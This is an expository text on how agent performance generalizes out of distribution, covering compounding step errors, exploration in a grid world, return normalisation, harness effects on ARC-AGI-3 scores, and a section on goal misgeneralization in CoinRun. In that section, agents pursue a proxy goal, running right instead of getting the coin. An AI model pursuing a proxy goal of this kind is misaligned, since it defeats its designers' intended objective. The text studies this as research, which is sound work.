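When a task takes many dependent steps, a linear trend between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on single steps can become a curve for success rates on whole tasks. An agent's actions also affect what it sees next, during both training and testing, so two agents with the same ID score can perform very differently OOD. For language models, the software around the model can also change a score by more than 40 points.

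### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent must get all $n$ steps of a task right and its errors are independent. If its accuracy per step is $p$ on ID tasks and $q$ on OOD tasks, its success rates on whole tasks are $p^n$ and $q^n$. The table uses an error rate of 1% per step on ID tasks and 2% on OOD tasks.

| Steps | ID success | OOD success | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 1 |
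| 10 | 90% | 82% | 9 |
| 30 | 74% | 55% | 19 |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 23 |
| 300 | 5% | 0.2% | 5 |

The gap shrinks again at the bottom only because the agent fails nearly every very long task of either kind.

Task length drops out of the relation between the two success rates:

$$S_{\mathrm{OOD}} = q^n = (p^n)^{\ln q/\ln p} = S_{\mathrm{ID}}^{\,k}, \qquad k = \frac{\ln q}{\ln p}.$$

Here $k$ is about 2.01, so OOD success is roughly the square of ID success at every length, and the trend is curved. One more point of ID success adds almost two points of OOD success near the top, one point at an ID success rate of 50%, and only 0.2 points at 10%. The plot is flat for weak agents and steep for strong ones, much like the plots for HANS, but here the way agents solve the task does not change.

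Probit axes remove most of the bend, leaving a slope of about 1.3 between ID success rates of 10% and 50% and about 1.2 between 50% and 90%. Logarithmic axes remove the bend completely, because $\ln S_{\mathrm{OOD}} = k \ln S_{\mathrm{ID}}$ is a straight line through the origin.

The exponent is the same for all task lengths but may differ between agents, so whole-task scores don't necessarily fall on one power curve, even if the single-step trend is perfect. Suppose agents' single-step accuracies lie exactly on a probit line with a slope of 1 that passes through 99% ID and 98% OOD. An agent with 90% ID accuracy then has 84.4% OOD accuracy and an exponent of 1.6, while an agent with 99.9% ID accuracy has 99.76% OOD accuracy and an exponent of 2.4. Over 100 steps, the stronger agent succeeds on 90% of ID tasks and 78% of OOD tasks, whereas an exponent of 2 would give 82% OOD.

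### Do errors in long tasks come independently?

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same simple model. With step accuracy $p$, the success rate falls to 50% after about $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Raising step accuracy by 0.9 percentage points therefore lets the agent take about ten times as many steps before its success rate falls to 50%. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the agent never corrects a mistake.

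They then tested whether accuracy stays constant from turn to turn. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many short words. In every turn, the model got one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have had an 86% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

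To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers wrote false answers into the record of earlier turns. The more false answers the record contained, the less accurate a model was at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but false answers lowered their accuracy too. The versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were equally accurate regardless of how many false answers the record contained.

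This dependence on earlier errors can't lower the success rate on a task that allows no mistakes, because the first error already fails the task. It can lower the success rate when the agent could still recover. Suppose an agent makes errors on 1% of ID steps and corrects 90% of them, but makes errors on 2% of OOD steps and corrects only 50%. Its uncorrected error rates are 0.1% and 1%, so the exponent is about 10 instead of 2. Over 100 steps, it succeeds on 90% of ID tasks and 37% of OOD tasks.

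Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, also found that accuracy declines within long tasks. Averaged over older language models, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a task to 44% in the last third. This is weaker evidence, since one wrong step may make the following ones wrong too. The paper's projections also don't follow from its own formula. For a step accuracy of 61%, Mittal projects 42% success over eight steps, but $0.61^8$ is about 2%.

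Errors can also fall on the same step every time. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long reasoning tasks, reports that a model that consistently gets one step wrong has practically no chance of finishing, even with a majority vote over several attempts. Its average step accuracy can still be very high.

Differences between tasks matter as much as differences between steps. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, but over 100 steps it succeeds on 57% of tasks, compared with 37% if every task had a 1% error rate. If a shift doubles the error rate on the hard tasks, overall success falls only to 51%, whereas squaring 57% would give 32%.

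The same mixture makes it hard to tell whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. METR, a research organisation, tests AI agents on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a person needs to complete them. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that agents have a constant chance of failure per minute of human time. Doubling the length of a task would then square the success rate. He called the evidence "merely suggestive", and in 2026 he concluded from new curve fits that the failure rate declines during a task.

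*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such fits can't establish that the failure rate declines during a task. Agents fail the hard tasks early, so mostly easy ones remain among the longer successes, and the combined failure rate falls even if it is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same task give more information. If the failure rate within tasks is constant, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that a single run succeeds on tasks twice as long. If the failure rate rises during a task, the tasks on which a single run has that same chance of success are less than twice as long.

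When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model's failure rate clearly declined. For the five strongest models in an older release of the data, the results pointed to a rising failure rate. In a newer release, nine of the ten strongest models gave the same result in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The test also assumes that short and long tasks have the same spread of difficulty, which can't be confirmed from the data. A rising rate could mean either that errors build up or that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people.

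The power curve therefore illustrates how quickly small differences grow, but there is little reason to expect real agents to follow it closely.

### An agent's actions determine its training data

A reinforcement learning agent collects its own training data by acting, so two agents can learn from different data in the same environment, whereas all the image classifiers in a testbed can train on the same photographs. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a five-by-five grid. In training, the agent always starts in one corner and must reach a goal in an adjacent corner. In the test, it starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal.

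The move that reaches the goal earns 2 points, and every other move loses 0.04. The shortest route takes four moves from the training start, for a return of 1.88, and eight moves from the test start, for a return of 1.72. An episode lasts at most 250 moves, so an agent that never reaches the goal gets a return of −10.

The agents use no neural network. They keep a table with an estimated value $Q(s,a)$ for every move $a$ in every square $s$, and differ only in how they explore:

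- The ε-greedy rule usually picks the move with the highest estimated value, but with probability ε it picks a random move.
- The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule picks the move with the highest value of $Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\ln t/N(s,a)}$, where $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N(s,a)$ is how often the agent has tried that move in that square, and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus.

Under UCB, a move that the agent has tried once gets ten times the bonus of a move it has tried 100 times. The agent therefore keeps testing moves that don't help on its usual route. An ε-greedy agent soon settles on the direct route along the edge and tends to learn little about the far side of the grid.

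Jiang and colleagues ran UCB and ε-greedy 100 times each, with 1,000 episodes per run. Both quickly reached the best possible return from the training start. From the new start, UCB reliably found the shortest route, while ε-greedy did much worse and varied a lot between runs. On a plot of test return against training return, the two rules would sit one above the other, so a line could not predict their different test returns from their training returns.

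Image classifiers and language models deviate from a trend mainly when their training data change. In reinforcement learning, changing the algorithm can also change the data, so agents should deviate more easily. The grid exaggerates this effect, since a neural network could apply some of what it learned on one square to others. The researchers also chose how strongly each rule explored based on its test return, which a developer can't do when the shift is unknown.

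The same problem can arise within a test episode. One mistake may take an agent to a situation it rarely met in training, where it is more likely to make another mistake. In the earlier example, the OOD error rate would then climb above 2% during the episode.

### Return is not a proportion

Return suits the probit scale only in games such as CoinRun, where an agent either completes a level or doesn't. In the grid game, return combines success with speed. From the test start, an agent that always reaches the goal after 20 moves gets 1.24, while one that takes the shortest route half the time and otherwise never arrives averages −4.14. If we rescale returns so that −10 becomes 0 and 1.72 becomes 1, the two agents score 0.96 and 0.50. The 0.50 happens to equal the second agent's success rate, but the first agent scores only 0.96 even though it succeeds every time.

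Such normalised returns help when averaging over games, but they don't change how well a line fits the trend within a single game on ordinary axes, because rescaling or shifting an axis leaves R² unchanged. On probit axes, the fit depends on the chosen limits. With limits of 0 and 10, returns of 5 and 8 are 0.84 probit units apart, but with limits of 0 and 20, they are only 0.42 apart. Changing the upper limit can therefore change whether the trend is straight.

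Return can also vary strongly between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Noise of this kind on the horizontal axis flattens the fitted line. If the true training returns of the algorithms have variance $\sigma_x^2$, single runs of one algorithm have variance $\sigma_e^2$, and each point averages $m$ runs, the expected slope shrinks by a factor of about

$$\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_e^2/m}.$$

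When both standard deviations are 2 points, plotting one run per algorithm gives half the true slope, while averaging five runs per algorithm gives 83% of it.

A confidence interval helps show whether an algorithm's distance from the line could be noise. With five runs and a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% interval for the average is about ±2.5 points. Testing each agent on more levels won't narrow the interval much if the variation comes from differences between training runs. An interval also can't separate speed from success or show that half the runs solved the game and half failed completely, so researchers need to report completion rates and plot individual runs as well.

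### The agent that ran past the coin

An agent can also keep its skills under a shift but use them for the wrong purpose. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin in its usual place at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

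In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and published exact success rates for 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple script that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so the agent's score doesn't show that it had partly learned to seek the coin. The researchers attribute the small difference to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. The sampling error is only about ±0.4 points because there were so many test levels, but the result comes from a single trained agent and doesn't show how much others would vary.

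The agents could have learned to run to the wall rather than to run right, since the coin always lay next to a wall in training. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. Another part of the network, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and its estimates hardly changed when the researchers removed the coin from the image. This part had learned to use the wall as a substitute for the coin, even though the agent's actions followed the rule "run right".

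A little variety in training can make a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents went for it much more often in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Mazes needed more variety. Agents kept relying on the cheese's location until the region near the top right corner where it could appear was quite large.

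Even if every agent in a testbed runs to the right, scores on the moved-coin levels might trend upward with ID scores, since agents that survive longer run into more coins by accident. Agents trained with a few moved coins would then lie far above that trend at about the same ID score.

Running right is a shortcut, like word overlap in natural language inference. Langosco and colleagues argue that shortcuts can have worse consequences when an agent learns them, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad situations. An agent that dies at the first obstacle and one that expertly runs past the coin both receive zero return, so the researchers counted the two kinds of failure separately.

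### One model with two scores

To play a game, a language model needs software called a harness, which passes observations to the model, carries out its actions and controls what it can see of its own past. In September 2026, the ARC Prize organisation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort.

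| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At high effort, changing only the harness changes the score by 45 points. Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points with one harness and by only three with the other.

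OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's earlier reasoning and summarised long histories. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and removed the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out much of the game again on each turn. OpenAI sells the interface the article recommends, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the general finding.

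A single-answer test has no such history to lose, but for agents, each point on a plot represents a model and its harness together. If researchers used one harness for the ID tasks and another for the OOD tasks, a model could appear far above or below the trend without any change in its ability. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a similar mistake in news coverage, including TNW's own, which compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness. On the same harness, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

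Using one harness for every model doesn't entirely remove the problem, because it may suit some models better than others. ARC Prize now reports results with both the Standard harness, which compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter, which comes closer to measuring what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

### Language-model agents in unfamiliar games

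ARC-AGI-3 also tests how language-model agents cope with new environments, where they must discover each game's rules and goal by acting. On the Standard harness, Astra had to rely on its own notes and developed a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the effects of controls and its planned moves. On 96% of levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize based this human baseline on tests with about 500 members of the public.

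These results are strong evidence that a language-model agent can learn unfamiliar games efficiently, at least when the games are this limited. ARC Prize notes that the games' mechanics are deterministic and their goals closed-ended, unlike much of the real world. OpenAI also points to a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial game released after the model's training cutoff. But one run is too few to estimate a success rate, and the model's training data may have covered the first game in the series.

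Neither example shows how much an agent's performance drops outside its training environments, because there is no ID score to compare with. Astra's developers may have trained it on many other games, and outsiders can't tell how closely those resembled the test. In a direct experiment, researchers would train a varied group of language-model agents on one set of games, then plot their scores on new levels of those games against their scores on different games. Every agent would need the same harness and action limit. The researchers would also have to report completion separately from efficiency, since ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on the number of actions as well as on success. By OpenAI's estimate, the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games.
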